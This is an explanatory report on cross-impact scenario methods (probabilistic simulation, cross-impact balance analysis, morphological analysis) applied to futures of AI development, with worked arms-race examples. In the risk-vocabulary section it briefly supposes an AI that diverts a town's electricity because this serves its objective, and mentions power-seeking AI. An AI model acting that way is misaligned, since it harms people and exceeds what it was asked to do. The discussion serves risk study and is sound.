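# Cross-impact scenario analysis of global futures for AI development

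## What is cross-impact scenario analysis, and why use it for AI?

Cross-impact scenario analysis is a method of building scenarios of the future from judgements about how uncertain developments affect one another. Analysts choose the developments that matter, ask experts how strongly each would help or hinder the others, and then work out, usually by computer, which combinations those judgements support. Planners have used it since the 1960s to study industries, national economies and world politics. More recently, researchers have applied it, or closely related methods, to artificial intelligence.

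For example, rivalry between states and the pace of AI progress can reinforce each other. A government that fears falling behind may spend heavily on AI and regulate it lightly, which speeds up progress. Rival governments then have more reason to fear falling behind, and they do the same. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022), the main study to apply a method of this family to global AI development, describes the link between race dynamics and the speed, timing and spread of AI as a "vicious circle".

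A forecaster can estimate the chances of two developments correctly and still misjudge how likely they are to happen together. Suppose an arms race and fast AI progress each have a 50% chance of happening. If neither affects the other, the chance of both is 25%. If each makes the other more likely, the chance of both is higher, up to 50%, and the chance of an arms race with slow progress falls by the same amount. The two separate forecasts aren't enough to work out how large this change is.

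### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario describes a possible future without claiming that it will happen, whereas a forecast states what will happen or how probable it is. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) review techniques that AI developers could borrow from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They point out that there is little evidence that scenarios actually occur, and that nobody should rely on them as predictions. Kilian and colleagues likewise say they are not trying to predict a particular technological path.

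In practice, scenario analysis and forecasting overlap. One form of cross-impact analysis produces a probability for every event, and those probabilities are forecasts in the ordinary sense. Kilian and colleagues also asked their respondents for likelihoods, and they rate one of their four futures as less likely than the other three.

Scenarios also differ in purpose. Exploratory scenarios describe what could happen, while normative scenarios describe what should happen, usually as a target from which planners work backwards. Both kinds date back to the mid-twentieth century. Herman Kahn, at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, wrote accounts of the future as if people living in it had written them, while Gaston Berger in France built normative scenarios to guide public policy. The AI study is exploratory. It presents its states of the world as possibilities, not recommendations, including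 one with international inspections of AI, modelled on nuclear inspections, and another in which cooperation between governments gradually disappears.

### Factors, states and the scenario space

The formal methods need a few exact terms. A *factor* is one uncertain feature of the future that a study varies, such as the pace of AI progress. A *state* is one of the values a factor can take, such as "fast". (The literature is untidy here. Factors also go by "descriptors" or "dimensions", states by "conditions" or "variants".) A toy model of AI futures might have four factors with three states each:

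| Factor | States |
|---|---|
| Pace of AI progress | slow, moderate, fast |
| Relations between states | cooperation, competition, arms race |
| Who holds advanced AI | one actor, several, almost anyone |
| Governance | weak, moderate, strong |

Formally, a *scenario* is a combination of one state for each factor. For example, one scenario combines fast progress, an arms race, a single holder and weak governance. The *scenario space* is the set of all such combinations.

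A *cross-impact judgement* is an expert's statement of how far one event or state makes another more or less likely, and the *cross-impact matrix* is the table of all the judgements in a study. Each judgement has a direction. The effect of an arms race on fast progress goes in one cell and the effect of fast progress on an arms race goes in another, and an expert may well think one effect is much stronger. The circle of rivalry and speed appears in the matrix as positive entries in both cells.

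The toy model has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 scenarios, few enough to read in an afternoon. Fourteen factors with three states each give 3¹⁴, or 4,782,969 scenarios. Reading those at one minute each, for 2,000 hours a year, would take about forty years. The model of Kilian and colleagues also has fourteen factors, but ten have three states and four have four, which gives 3¹⁰ × 4⁴ = 15,116,544 scenarios.

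The number of judgements grows far more slowly than the number of scenarios, which makes the approach workable. Fourteen factors form 14 × 13 = 182 ordered pairs, and each pair needs nine judgements, so 1,638 judgements cover nearly five million scenarios. That is a lot of questions to put to experts, but people can answer them. With four factors the method saves no work, because the matrix needs 108 judgements to sort 81 scenarios, and reading the scenarios would be quicker. A table of pairs also has no separate cell for an effect that appears only when three states coincide, such as rivalry that speeds up AI only where chips are plentiful and governance is weak.

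### Where the method came from

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised the cross-impact method in 1966. Gordon (1994), in *Cross-Impact Method*, recalls that it grew from the question of whether people could base forecasts on their perceptions of how future events may interact. The first application was a card game called *Future*, and the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company gave away many thousands of copies as a promotion. Each card described a future event and gave its starting probability, which came largely from Gordon and Helmer's judgement. Players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event occurred. If it did, they turned the card over to see how it changed the probabilities of other events, for example raising that of event 12 by 10 per cent and lowering that of event 53 by 15 per cent. When the cards ran out, players had one stack of events that had happened and another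 of events that had not, which together made a scenario.

The game also let players invest in an event they favoured, as a company invests in research. A player might sometimes do better to invest in an earlier event whose cross-impacts would raise the odds of the one they wanted. So the method had a normative use from the start, which was to look for interventions that would make a better future more likely.

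In 1968 Gordon and a colleague, Hayward, programmed the game at the University of California, Los Angeles. They expressed the impacts as coefficients from −10 to +10, ran the game many times, and counted how often each event occurred. Many variants followed in the 1970s. Teachers adapted the game for subjects such as urban crises, one researcher simulated the economy of Uruguay, and users of a French version applied it to aircraft construction, the nuclear industry and world geopolitics.

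Intelligence analysts also adopted the method early, and the CIA was interested in it by the late 1960s or early 1970s. Their looser version covers political circumstances and popular opinion as well as discrete events, and analysts can enter a plus or minus sign where Gordon would have wanted a number. They can fill in such a matrix without mathematical training, but a second team is less likely to reproduce it.

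Both lines continue into work on AI. Glenn's (2024) obituary of Gordon, *A great gentle Giant has left us*, records that Gordon was still analysing an expert survey on artificial general intelligence at the end of his life, aged 93. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey all worked at the National Intelligence University, a US government institution.

### Three forms of the method

In the probabilistic form, experts estimate how likely each event is, and how likely it would become if each of the other events occurred. A computer then runs through the events many times, adjusting the probabilities as it goes. The share of runs in which an event occurs becomes its new probability.

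Cross-impact balance analysis (CIB), which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published in 2006, uses scores instead of probabilities. Analysts score how strongly each state promotes or hinders every other, and a program adds up the scores and looks for scenarios that sustain themselves. Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes these scenarios as the "possible stable futures" of a system.

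In general morphological analysis (GMA), analysts list every possible combination of states, then remove any that contain an incompatible pair.

GMA differs from the other methods because its judgment that two states cannot coexist has no direction or strength. On its own, such a judgment cannot express that rivalry drives AI development more than AI development drives rivalry. Kilian and colleagues call their method a variation of GMA, while Koessler and Schuett cite the same work as an example of cross-impact analysis. The cross-impact label is looser but defensible, since Kilian and colleagues go on to study how their factors relate to each other, but they did not ask experts how one state would change the chances of another.

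### The AI vocabulary

*High-level machine intelligence* is AI that can do most human cognitive tasks. Kilian and colleagues gave their respondents roughly this definition, deliberately leaving open whether the system would also match people in every domain. Other surveys use stricter or looser definitions, so a predicted date for high-level machine intelligence means little without the definition used.

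*Takeoff* is the speed at which AI advances from its present abilities to very high ones. The study defines a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or longer, and a moderate one as lasting between some months and a decade. A fast takeoff takes only minutes, hours or days, because a system of about human ability repeatedly improves itself. Takeoff is separate from the timeline, which is the date when high-level machine intelligence arrives, so a fast takeoff could still be fifty years away.

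*Diffusion* here means how widely advanced AI is held, rather than how many firms have adopted it, which is what economists often mean by the word. It is centralised if only one laboratory or government programme has the system, multipolar if leading companies in several countries have reached rough parity, and decentralised if open-source networks make the technology widely available and running it takes few resources.

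The study also sorts the risks of advanced AI into four classes. *Misuse* is intentional harm, such as an attacker using AI to break into computers faster or to make convincing fake video. *Accidents* are unintended failures traceable to the system or its developer. Kilian and colleagues cite the 2010 "flash crash" as a precedent. Automated trading helped drive the US stock market down 600 points in five minutes.

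*Agential* risk comes from systems that pursue goals in their own way. The study gives the example of an AI that manages the electricity supply to two towns and diverts power from a third because doing so serves its objective and nobody told it not to. The evidence available in 2022 was of milder behavior. In a 2019 OpenAI experiment, agents playing hide-and-seek in a simulated world learned on their own to build shelters and keep objects away from the other team.

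*Structural* risk is harm that arises from how AI changes incentives, institutions or the balance of power, rather than from a single misuser or malfunction. For example, states might build AI into military command and supply systems, and each might grow less sure that its own nuclear deterrent, or its rival's, would behave as expected. This would make the situation more dangerous even though nothing had broken and nobody had attacked.

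Koessler and Schuett use only three classes and count a power-seeking AI as an accident because no human intended the harm. A separate fourth class is useful if, as Kilian and colleagues think, a system that competently pursues the wrong goal needs different remedies from one that breaks down. The classes don't rank failures by severity, since an accident can be catastrophic and an agential failure trivial.

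Cross-impact analysis models how factors affect each other, so it is most useful for studying structural risks. These risks are hard to find by examining one AI system or one factor at a time, because the harm comes from the interactions between factors.

### What it offers for AI

*Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, a page from ZIRIUS, the Stuttgart research centre where CIB originated, recommends methods of this kind for subjects where people understand the connections only qualitatively and there are too many of them for "mental analysis". AI fits that description well. There are no past arrivals of high-level machine intelligence to fit a statistical model to, but many people have considered views on which factors drive which others.

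The first benefit of cross-impact analysis is that it makes assumptions explicit. Anyone who writes a single story about the future of AI has to decide whether rivalry speeds up the technology, and that decision usually goes unstated. In a cross-impact matrix, it is recorded as an entry, so a critic who disagrees can change it, run the analysis again and see whether the results change in any important way. Gordon counts what experts learn while filling in the matrix among the method's major benefits, since an expert who finds that two of his estimates contradict each other has to give one up. He also warns that the study can't account for any influence the analysts leave out of the matrix.

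Stating assumptions openly does not make them correct. Koessler and Schuett see theoretical reasons why cross-impact analysis might improve forecasts, but they found no empirical studies of its accuracy, and they note that the work can take several months. They "encourage" AI developers to try it before particularly important decisions, the weakest of their three levels of endorsement. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of measures for general-purpose AI, has since included it.

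The second benefit is broader coverage of possible futures. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) observes that predictions made from within a single discipline tend to fare poorly, partly because of hidden feedback and partial perspectives, and that utopias and dystopias draw attention that the many futures between them deserve. A storyteller picks combinations that feel natural, but a search through all the combinations also finds ones that don't, such as an arms race in which AI advances slowly, or fast progress among states that cooperate. One of the four futures in the AI study combines fierce international competition with fairly good safety standards. Kilian and colleagues remark that similar scenarios seldom include this pairing. Whether it is a discovery or a by-product of the scoring depends on how the method turns judgements into scenarios.

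## How does the method work when experts give probabilities?

Gordon and Hayward tried their 1968 procedure on a past event, the American decision to deploy the Minuteman missile, and on the future of transport. They supplied all the estimates themselves. In later studies, a panel of experts usually gives the estimates, but the steps are much the same.

### Gordon and Hayward's procedure

Analysts draw up the list of events from reading, interviews and their own ideas. They must define each event so that observers can agree afterwards whether it happened by a given date. "Costs rise significantly" is too vague, so it might become "costs rise by more than 20% in real terms". An AI study would have to define "arms race" just as precisely, for example as two governments each doubling their military spending on AI within five years. Most studies use between 10 and 40 events, according to Gordon.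 Ten events require 90 judgements about pairs and forty require 1,560, and he warns that people are likely to lose concentration before finishing a matrix of that size.

Experts then estimate the initial probability of each event, and judge how its occurrence would affect each of the others. Gordon and Hayward described an effect by its direction, its strength and the time it has to work. With these numbers in place, the computer does the following:

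1. It picks an undecided event at random.
2. It draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below the event's current probability, the event occurs.
3. If the event occurs, the computer adjusts the probabilities of the events that are still undecided.
4. It repeats these steps until it has decided every event, which gives one scenario.

Gordon and Hayward ran this 1,000 times, which is enough to estimate each event's final probability (the share of runs in which it occurred) to within about three percentage points. The computer decided the events in random order, except that when one event had to come before another, it decided the earlier event first.

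The adjustment in step 3 uses a formula. Regrouped so that a positive *k* raises the probability, it is:

P′ = P + k × S × ((t − tₘ) / t) × P × (1 − P)

Here P is the affected event's probability before the adjustment, and P′ is its probability after. The direction *k* is +1 if the event that has just occurred helps the affected event and −1 if it hinders it. The strength S lies between 0 and 1. The study looks *t* years ahead, and the event that has just occurred happens in year *tₘ*, so an early event has more effect than a late one. Gordon and Hayward chose this curve mainly for convenience, because it keeps probabilities between 0 and 1 and leaves probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 unchanged.

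In an invented example, rapid AI progress has an initial probability of 0.4 and an arms race has an initial probability of 0.6. The horizon is 20 years, the arms race would begin in year 5, and its effect on progress is positive with a strength of 0.8. If the race occurs, the probability of rapid progress rises by 0.8 × 15/20 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.144, to 0.544.

The final probability of rapid progress (A) rises by less than that. In half the runs, the computer decides A before the arms race (B), so B can't affect A, which keeps its probability of 0.4. In the other half, the computer decides B first, and B occurs 60% of the time, so A's average probability is 0.6 × 0.544 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.486. Over all runs, A occurs about 44% of the time.

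The formula has two weaknesses. Selwyn Enzer, who later worked on the method with Gordon, objected that it can't change the probability of an unlikely event by much. P × (1 − P) is largest when P is 0.5, so an event that starts at 0.05 can't rise above 0.0975, however strongly another event promotes it. The formula also leaves probabilities unchanged when an event fails to occur. If an arms race speeds up AI, the absence of one should lower the chance of rapid progress, but in the example that chance stays at 0.4. Gordon and Hayward regarded this as an oversimplification.

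The later version that Gordon describes fixes both problems by working with odds (a probability divided by one minus that probability). In his example, an event starts at 0.25, and experts put it at 0.60 if a second event occurs. Its odds go from 0.33 to 1.5, so the program multiplies them by 4.5 whenever the second event occurs. When the second event doesn't occur, the program multiplies the odds by a factor below 1.

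### Comparing the results

After the runs, analysts compare each event's final probability with its initial one. The events whose probabilities changed most depend most on the other events on the list. Among the future modes of transport in Gordon and Hayward's study, the probability of fast underground trains rose the most. Gordon and Hayward attributed the rise to changing customer preferences, social customs and new technology.

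Analysts can also test a policy by setting an event's probability to 1 and rerunning the analysis. Gordon works through a small study of the chemical industry in which experts put the probability of declining returns on conventional research at 0.20, rising to 0.40 if governments intervene more in innovation. When he sets the probability of intervention to 1, the probability of declining returns rises to only 0.29.

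The result of 0.29 is about halfway between 0.20 and 0.40, and the other results of the same test also fall about halfway between the initial probability and the experts' conditional one. This happens because the computer decides events in random order, so in half the runs it settles whether returns decline before it reaches the policy intervention that is supposed to influence them. Reading 0.29 as the effect of the policy would therefore understate the effect the experts estimated by about half. Deciding the policy event first, as Gordon and Hayward did with events that had to come early, would avoid the problem.

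### Coherence

In the AI example, the rise from 0.40 to 0.44 makes sense only if the expert judged rapid progress without considering arms races. This is hard because someone thinking about the pace of AI will probably already have rivalry between states in mind, and the simulation then counts the arms race twice. In many studies, researchers therefore ask experts for initial probabilities that take the other events into account. The final probabilities should then be close to the initial ones, and Gordon attributes any gap to inconsistent judgements or to the neglect of effects involving three or more events.

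Probabilities of this kind have to satisfy a rule:

P(A) = P(A|B) × P(B) + P(A|not B) × P(not B)

P(A|B) means the probability of A given that B occurs. The overall probability of rapid progress is the average of its probabilities with and without an arms race, weighted by how likely each situation is.

Suppose an expert gives a probability of 0.4 for rapid progress, 0.6 for an arms race, and 0.7 for rapid progress given an arms race. The probability of both is then 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. This can't be higher than the probability of rapid progress, which the expert put at 0.4, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong.

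If the expert lowers the 0.7 to 0.6, the chance of both becomes 0.36. That leaves 0.04 for rapid progress without an arms race. Since there is no arms race in 40% of futures, P(A|not B) must be 0.04 / 0.4 = 0.10. The full picture is:

| | Arms race | No arms race | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| No rapid progress | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

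The table now determines all the remaining probabilities, including the effect in the other direction. The probability of an arms race given rapid progress must be 0.36 / 0.40 = 0.9. If the expert separately estimates it at 0.7, the answers contradict each other, although each sounds reasonable alone.

A program can calculate the possible range for P(A|B) before the expert answers. P(A|B) can't be more than P(A) / P(B), and it can't be less than (P(A) + P(B) − 1) / P(B), or zero if that is negative. For the AI example, the range is 0 to 0.67. In Gordon's example, where P(A) is 0.5 and P(B) is 0.6, it is 0.17 to 0.83. An answer outside the range is inconsistent with the expert's other estimates, but only the expert can decide which number to change.

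Even careful estimates often break these rules. *A probabilistic cross‐impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis* (Roponen and Salo, 2023) uses plausible-looking judgements about a fictional island nation planning its electricity supply. Multiplying out the judgements for nuclear and renewable power gives probabilities that add up to 1.014 across all the combinations, instead of 1. The error is small for one pair of factors, but a real study has dozens of pairs, and correcting one pair can introduce an error in another.

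### What pairs of events leave open

Coherent judgements about pairs of events may not determine how likely larger combinations are. Suppose that rapid AI progress, an arms race and weak governance each have a probability of 0.5, and that each pair has a 0.25 chance of happening together. Learning that one of them will happen doesn't change the odds of either of the others, so the events look unrelated. But the chance of all three can be anything from 0 to 0.25, although most people would conclude that it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125.

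To see why, call the chance of all three *x*. Each pair happens together 25% of the time, so each pair happens without the third event with probability 0.25 − *x*. Each event then has a probability of *x* left over for happening alone, and the chance that none of them happens is 0.25 − *x*. None of these can be negative, so *x* must lie between 0 and 0.25, and any value in that range fits the judgements exactly:

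| | All three | Exactly two | Exactly one | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Independent | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Highest | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

In the first row, any two of the events rule out the third, while in the last row any two guarantee it. This difference matters a great deal if the three events together would be a catastrophe, but analysts cannot detect it by asking experts only about pairs of events.

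The gap widens quickly as the list of events grows. With three events, the experts supply six numbers (three initial probabilities and three for the pairs), while a full description needs seven. With ten events, they supply 55 and a full description needs 1,023. Gordon acknowledges that the important interactions may involve three or more events, but says asking about them would make collecting judgements far more complex.

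Gordon's simulation produces a probability for all three events together, which in this example would be 0.125. The experts didn't supply that figure. The program calculates it by multiplying one odds ratio by the next, which assumes that each influence works the same way whatever else has happened.

### Choosing the best fit

One response is to drop the event-by-event simulation and estimate the probabilities of whole scenarios directly. With six events there are 2⁶ = 64 scenarios, and their probabilities must add up to 1. Any such set of probabilities is coherent, so the method looks for the set closest to the experts' answers. Duperrin and Godet introduced a method of this kind in France in 1974, called SMIC, from the French for "cross-impact systems and matrices". They asked experts for the probability of each event, and for its probability if each other event does or doesn't occur. SMIC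 studies could collect these answers by post, since the experts didn't have to meet to resolve every contradiction.

Roponen and Salo use the same idea for factors with more than two states. They keep the experts' initial probabilities unchanged and minimise the squared differences between the stated and fitted probabilities of each pair. They applied the method to the effects of 3D printing on the Finnish Defence Forces. Simulation can estimate the chance of a single event quite well, but they point out that it estimates rare scenarios poorly. A scenario with a probability of one in 10,000 will most likely not appear in 1,000 runs, even if it is the one planners most need to know about.

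However, the best fit can introduce claims that the expert never made. In the earlier example, the expert gave the incoherent answers P(A) = 0.4, P(B) = 0.6 and P(A|B) = 0.7. These imply a joint probability of 0.42, but the joint probability cannot exceed P(A), so if the 0.4 and 0.6 stay fixed, the closest possible value is 0.40. The fitted P(A|B) is then 0.67, only slightly below the expert's 0.7, but P(A|not B) is now zero, which makes rapid AI progress impossible without an arms race. Roponen and Salo's method helps here because it also lists the judgements that differ most from the fit, so that the expert can reconsider them.

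Fitting doesn't determine what the pairs leave open either. In the example with three events, every value from 0 to 0.25 fits equally well. Roponen and Salo start their solver from equal values, which tends to give a result close to an even spread. They consider this appropriate when nobody has said anything about the dependencies. It is a sensible default, but it gives the catastrophic combination no special attention. As a further check, they suggest searching among the equally good fits for the one that makes a chosen scenario as likely as possible.

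To keep the calculation manageable, the method adds one factor at a time, and the probabilities already set do not change when a later factor is added. The recommended order puts factors first if later ones don't affect them. Two factors that affect each other, as rivalry and AI progress may, have no such order.

### Reporting bounds

The alternative is to report the whole range that the judgements allow. Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2021) developed a method for this in *Using cross‐impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment*, with nuclear waste repositories in mind. Regulators of such sites want a conservative estimate, which may overstate the risk but doesn't understate it, because missing a real danger is far worse than taking an unnecessary precaution. Studies that describe only a few scenarios can understate the risk, since the scenarios they leave out carry risk too.

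The method treats each judgement as a constraint on the probabilities of all the scenarios, and experts may give ranges instead of single numbers. In the AI example, an expert might say that P(A|B) is between 0.50 and 0.65. The chance of both events is then between 0.30 and 0.39, and the chance of rapid progress without an arms race is between 0.025 and 0.25. The computer finds the lowest and highest overall risk that the constraints allow. If a catastrophe required all three events in the earlier example, the range would be 0 to 0.25, and a cautious regulator would plan for 0.25.

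Salo and colleagues also try to prevent contradictions during the interview. Before each question, the program works out which answers would be consistent with the earlier ones. They measure a cross-impact as the ratio P(A|B) / P(A), which is how many times as likely A becomes when B is known to occur. If the initial probabilities are 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, the highest possible ratio is 1.67, so the program would not allow the expert's answer of 0.7 for P(A|B), which gives a ratio of 1.75.

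Bounds are better for safety decisions because they show how much the experts have left open. A range of 0 to 0.25 doesn't settle much, but analysts can see from it that they need to ask about the three events together. The approach fails if the experts' judgements contradict each other, and the computation becomes difficult with many factors. Turning probabilities into a level of risk also requires an estimate of the harm in every scenario. Engineers can model how a waste repository leaks, but nobody has a comparable model of the harm from an AI arms race. The upper bound is conservative only if the experts' ranges contain the true values.

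Simulations can also produce percentages that are not probabilities. Ross (2026), in the preprint *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, runs a score-based form of cross-impact analysis over time and warns that the reported shares of runs are neither scenario probabilities nor conservative bounds on risk.

### Influence or correlation?

Gordon's chemical industry example includes two judgements that cannot both hold under the ordinary rules of probability. A sixfold expansion in the use of plastics raises the chance of government intervention from 0.20 to 0.30, because it increases demand for consumer protection. Intervention lowers the chance of that expansion from 0.15 to 0.10. Together, the two judgements are still a reasonable description of cause and effect. An AI study might contain a similar pair, in which rapid progress leads to strict regulation, which then slows progress.

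As conditional probabilities, however, the two judgements can't both be right. The first implies a probability of 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045 that both events happen, and the second implies 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02. If learning of one event makes another more likely, then learning of the other must make the first more likely too. Gordon's test for single entries doesn't detect the conflict, because each judgement is within the permitted range when checked separately.

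The question "if B occurs, how likely is A?" is ambiguous. An expert could read it as a question about influence ("if something brought B about, how would that change A?") or about correlation ("if you learned that B was going to happen, how likely would you think A was?"). Koessler and Schuett conflate the two in their review for AI developers. They describe cross-impact analysis both as a combination of causal mapping and expert polling and as the analysis of forecasts about correlations between events.

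Salo and colleagues choose correlation over causation, so their ratio is the same in both directions. In the AI example, it is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 from arms race to progress and 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 from progress to arms race. This halves the number of questions and makes the rules of probability apply. Roponen and Salo illustrate the difference between correlation and causation with two fire alarms, one that detects heat and one that detects smoke. Neither alarm sets off the other, but if one is ringing, the other probably is too, because a fire triggers both.

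The coherence rule applies only to this second meaning. The expert who said 0.7 might have been thinking of influence. If governments deliberately started an arms race, even in futures that would otherwise have had none, the chance of rapid progress could rise to 0.7 without contradiction. An analyst who "corrected" that answer would replace a sound judgement with an answer to a different question.

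The distinction matters most when a policy changes one factor. Suppose governments sign a treaty that reliably prevents an arms race. In the coherent version of the AI example, the chance of rapid progress is 0.6 with a race and 0.1 without one. If the race causes the progress and nothing else links the two, the treaty cuts the chance of rapid progress from 0.4 to 0.1.

But a common cause can produce the same numbers. Suppose there is a 50% chance that computing power becomes very cheap. If it does, an arms race is certain and rapid progress has a 70% chance. If it doesn't, an arms race has a 20% chance and rapid progress has a 10% chance. Neither affects the other directly. The overall probabilities are again 0.4 for rapid progress, 0.6 for an arms race and 0.36 for both, so every conditional probability is the same as before. But here the treaty has no effect on the probability of rapid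 progress, which stays at 0.4. The treaty would also have no effect on it if rapid progress caused arms races and not the other way round.

Correlation is enough for estimating how likely a dangerous combination of outcomes is, because the estimate doesn't require knowing why they occur together. Salo and colleagues also stress that researchers can check correlational ratios against how often the outcomes actually occur together. Gordon's policy tests need the causal reading, because they change one event and trace the consequences through the matrix. Roponen and Salo build a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, from their results and use it for what-if questions. If a user enters "no arms race", the network gives the probabilities of other outcomes given that there is no arms race. These probabilities show the effects of a treaty that prevents an arms race only if the links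 in the network are causal, so a study meant to guide policy has to ask the experts about causes directly.

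## How does the method find combinations of conditions that hold together?

In cross-impact balance analysis (CIB), the form that uses scores instead of probabilities, analysts ask experts about causes directly. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) dates the method to 2001, five years before Weimer-Jehle published it in full. Critics of the older cross-impact methods had objected to complex calculations based on expert judgements. CIB still uses expert judgements but simplifies the calculation to adding small whole numbers and comparing the totals.

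### Scores and sums

Scores usually run from −3, meaning that one state strongly hinders another, to +3, meaning that it strongly promotes it. A score of 0 means that it has no direct effect. The scores cover only direct effects. For example, if rivalry between governments concentrates AI in fewer hands only because it speeds up progress, the score for rivalry on concentration should be 0. The calculation already includes that effect through the scores for rivalry on pace and for pace on concentration, so scoring it again would count it twice.

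Weimer-Jehle recommends that the scores for one state's influence on all the states of another factor add up to zero. If rivalry promotes fast progress, for example, it also hinders slow progress. The rule mainly keeps the experts' answers logical. The algorithm works without it, because adding the same number to all of these scores raises the totals equally and doesn't change which is highest.

To test a scenario, the program takes each factor in turn and adds up the support that each of its states receives from the rest of the scenario. The impact sum of state *l* of factor *j* is:

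θⱼ(l) = Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)

Here zᵢ is the state that the scenario assigns to factor *i*, and Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l) is the score that this state gives to state *l* of factor *j*. The sum covers every factor except *j* itself. The scenario is consistent if, for every factor *j* and every state *l* of that factor:

θⱼ(zⱼ) ≥ θⱼ(l)

A scenario is consistent if each factor is in the state that the rest of the scenario favours most. A state that ties for the highest sum also counts.

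### A worked example

An invented model of AI futures has three factors with two states each. Governments either cooperate (C) or are rivals (V), AI progress is slow (S) or fast (F), and advanced AI is concentrated in few hands (K) or widely held (W). The matrix is:

| Influence of ↓ on → | C | V | S | F | K | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation (C) | | | +2 | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| Rivalry (V) | | | −2 | +2 | +2 | −2 |
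| Slow progress (S) | +1 | −1 | | | −1 | +1 |
| Fast progress (F) | −2 | +2 | | | +1 | −1 |
| Concentrated (K) | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | | |
| Wide (W) | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | | |

Rivalry and fast progress promote each other, as in the vicious circle from the start of this report. Rivalry also concentrates AI, because governments keep their best systems to themselves. Wide diffusion speeds up progress a little, since more people can work on the technology.

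In the scenario C-F-W, governments cooperate, progress is fast and AI is widely held. Cooperation receives −2 from fast progress and +1 from wide diffusion, a total of −1, while rivalry receives +2 and −1, a total of +1. Slow progress receives +2 from cooperation and −1 from wide diffusion, a total of +1, while fast progress totals −1. Concentrated and wide diffusion tie at 0. The scenario is inconsistent because two of its three states, cooperation and fast progress, score lower than their alternatives.

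The same sums for all eight scenarios are:

| Scenario | Race (C / V) | Pace (S / F) | Diffusion (K / W) | States with more support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-S-K | 0 / 0 | +3 / −3 | −2 / +2 | W |
| **C-S-W** | +2 / −2 | +1 / −1 | −2 / +2 | none: consistent |
| C-F-K | −3 / +3 | +3 / −3 | 0 / 0 | V, S |
| C-F-W | −1 / +1 | +1 / −1 | 0 / 0 | V, S |
| V-S-K | 0 / 0 | −1 / +1 | +1 / −1 | F |
| V-S-W | +2 / −2 | −3 / +3 | +1 / −1 | C, F, K |
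| **V-F-K** | −3 / +3 | −1 / +1 | +3 / −3 | none: consistent |
| V-F-W | −1 / +1 | −3 / +3 | +3 / −3 | K |

Only two scenarios are consistent. In C-S-W, governments cooperate, progress is slow and many people hold the technology. In V-F-K, rivals make fast progress on AI that few people control. Both contain some tension. In V-F-K, for instance, concentration slows progress, but rivalry speeds it up by more.

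Two further numbers measure how secure a consistent scenario is. The *consistency value* is the smallest lead that any chosen state has over its best alternative. It is 2 for both scenarios, and pace is the weakest factor in each. The *total impact score* adds the sums of all the chosen states, giving 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 for C-S-W and 3 + 1 + 3 = 7 for V-F-K.

The test can also reveal connections that nobody entered. In Weimer-Jehle's example, five people influence one another's opinions on a public question, and each of them agrees, disagrees or is indifferent. Only 2 of the 243 combinations are consistent, and in both of them two of the people, Tom and Ray, hold the same opinion, although neither influences the other directly.

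### Succession

Instead of checking every scenario, a program can start from any one of them and repair it. It moves each factor to the state with the highest impact sum, changing all the factors at once, and then recalculates:

z′ⱼ = the state *l* with the highest θⱼ(l), for every factor *j*

In the example, a factor whose states tie keeps its current state. Weimer-Jehle calls this procedure *succession*. One round is often not enough, because each repair changes the support other factors receive. But the number of scenarios is finite, so the program must eventually either reach a scenario that no longer changes or return to one it has already visited, completing a cycle.

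From C-F-W, succession takes four steps:

C-F-W → V-S-W → C-F-K → V-S-K → V-F-K

In the first step, fast progress turns cooperation into rivalry and, at the same time, cooperation slows progress. This produces V-S-W, the combination with the worst fit, in which all three factors have to change. The path then settles in the scenario of rivalry, fast progress and concentration.

Six of the eight scenarios, including V-F-K itself, end in V-F-K. The other two, C-S-K and C-S-W, end in C-S-W. The number of scenarios that lead to a consistent scenario is its *weight*. The 6 to 2 split depends on how the program makes repairs, so it can't be read as odds. Suppose the program changes only the factor with the largest gap between its current sum and its highest one. In C-F-W and C-F-K, race and pace have equal gaps, so the analyst has to choose which changes first. The split stays 6 to 2 if race changes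 first, but becomes 4 to 4 if pace does, because every scenario that starts with cooperation then keeps it.

Weimer-Jehle describes two further rules. One allows a factor to move only to a neighbouring state, and the other always repairs the fastest-reacting factor first. All the rules lead to the same consistent scenarios, which therefore depend only on the experts' scores. The weights and cycles can differ between rules, so the weights also reflect an assumption about how the world adjusts, which the experts may never have discussed.

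### Changing one judgement

Rivalry doesn't necessarily concentrate AI, because a company or government that has fallen behind might release its models openly to weaken the leader's position. An expert who finds this convincing could change the scores for rivalry's effect on diffusion from K +2, W −2 to K −2, W +2.

In V-F-K, the sum for concentration then falls from +3 to −1, while the sum for wide diffusion rises from −3 to +1, so V-F-K is no longer consistent. V-F-W is now consistent, because rivalry leads by +1 to −1, fast progress by +3 to −3 and wide diffusion by +1 to −1. Revising one judgement has therefore replaced a race among a few powerful holders of AI with a race in which almost anyone can hold it. C-S-W is still consistent, because it contains no rivalry.

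The analyst can also work out how large the change has to be. V-F-K remains consistent as long as the score for rivalry on concentration is at least −1. At −1, V-F-K and V-F-W are both consistent, with a tie on diffusion. Experts therefore don't need to settle whether the score should be +2 or 0, but the choice between 0 and −2 affects the result.

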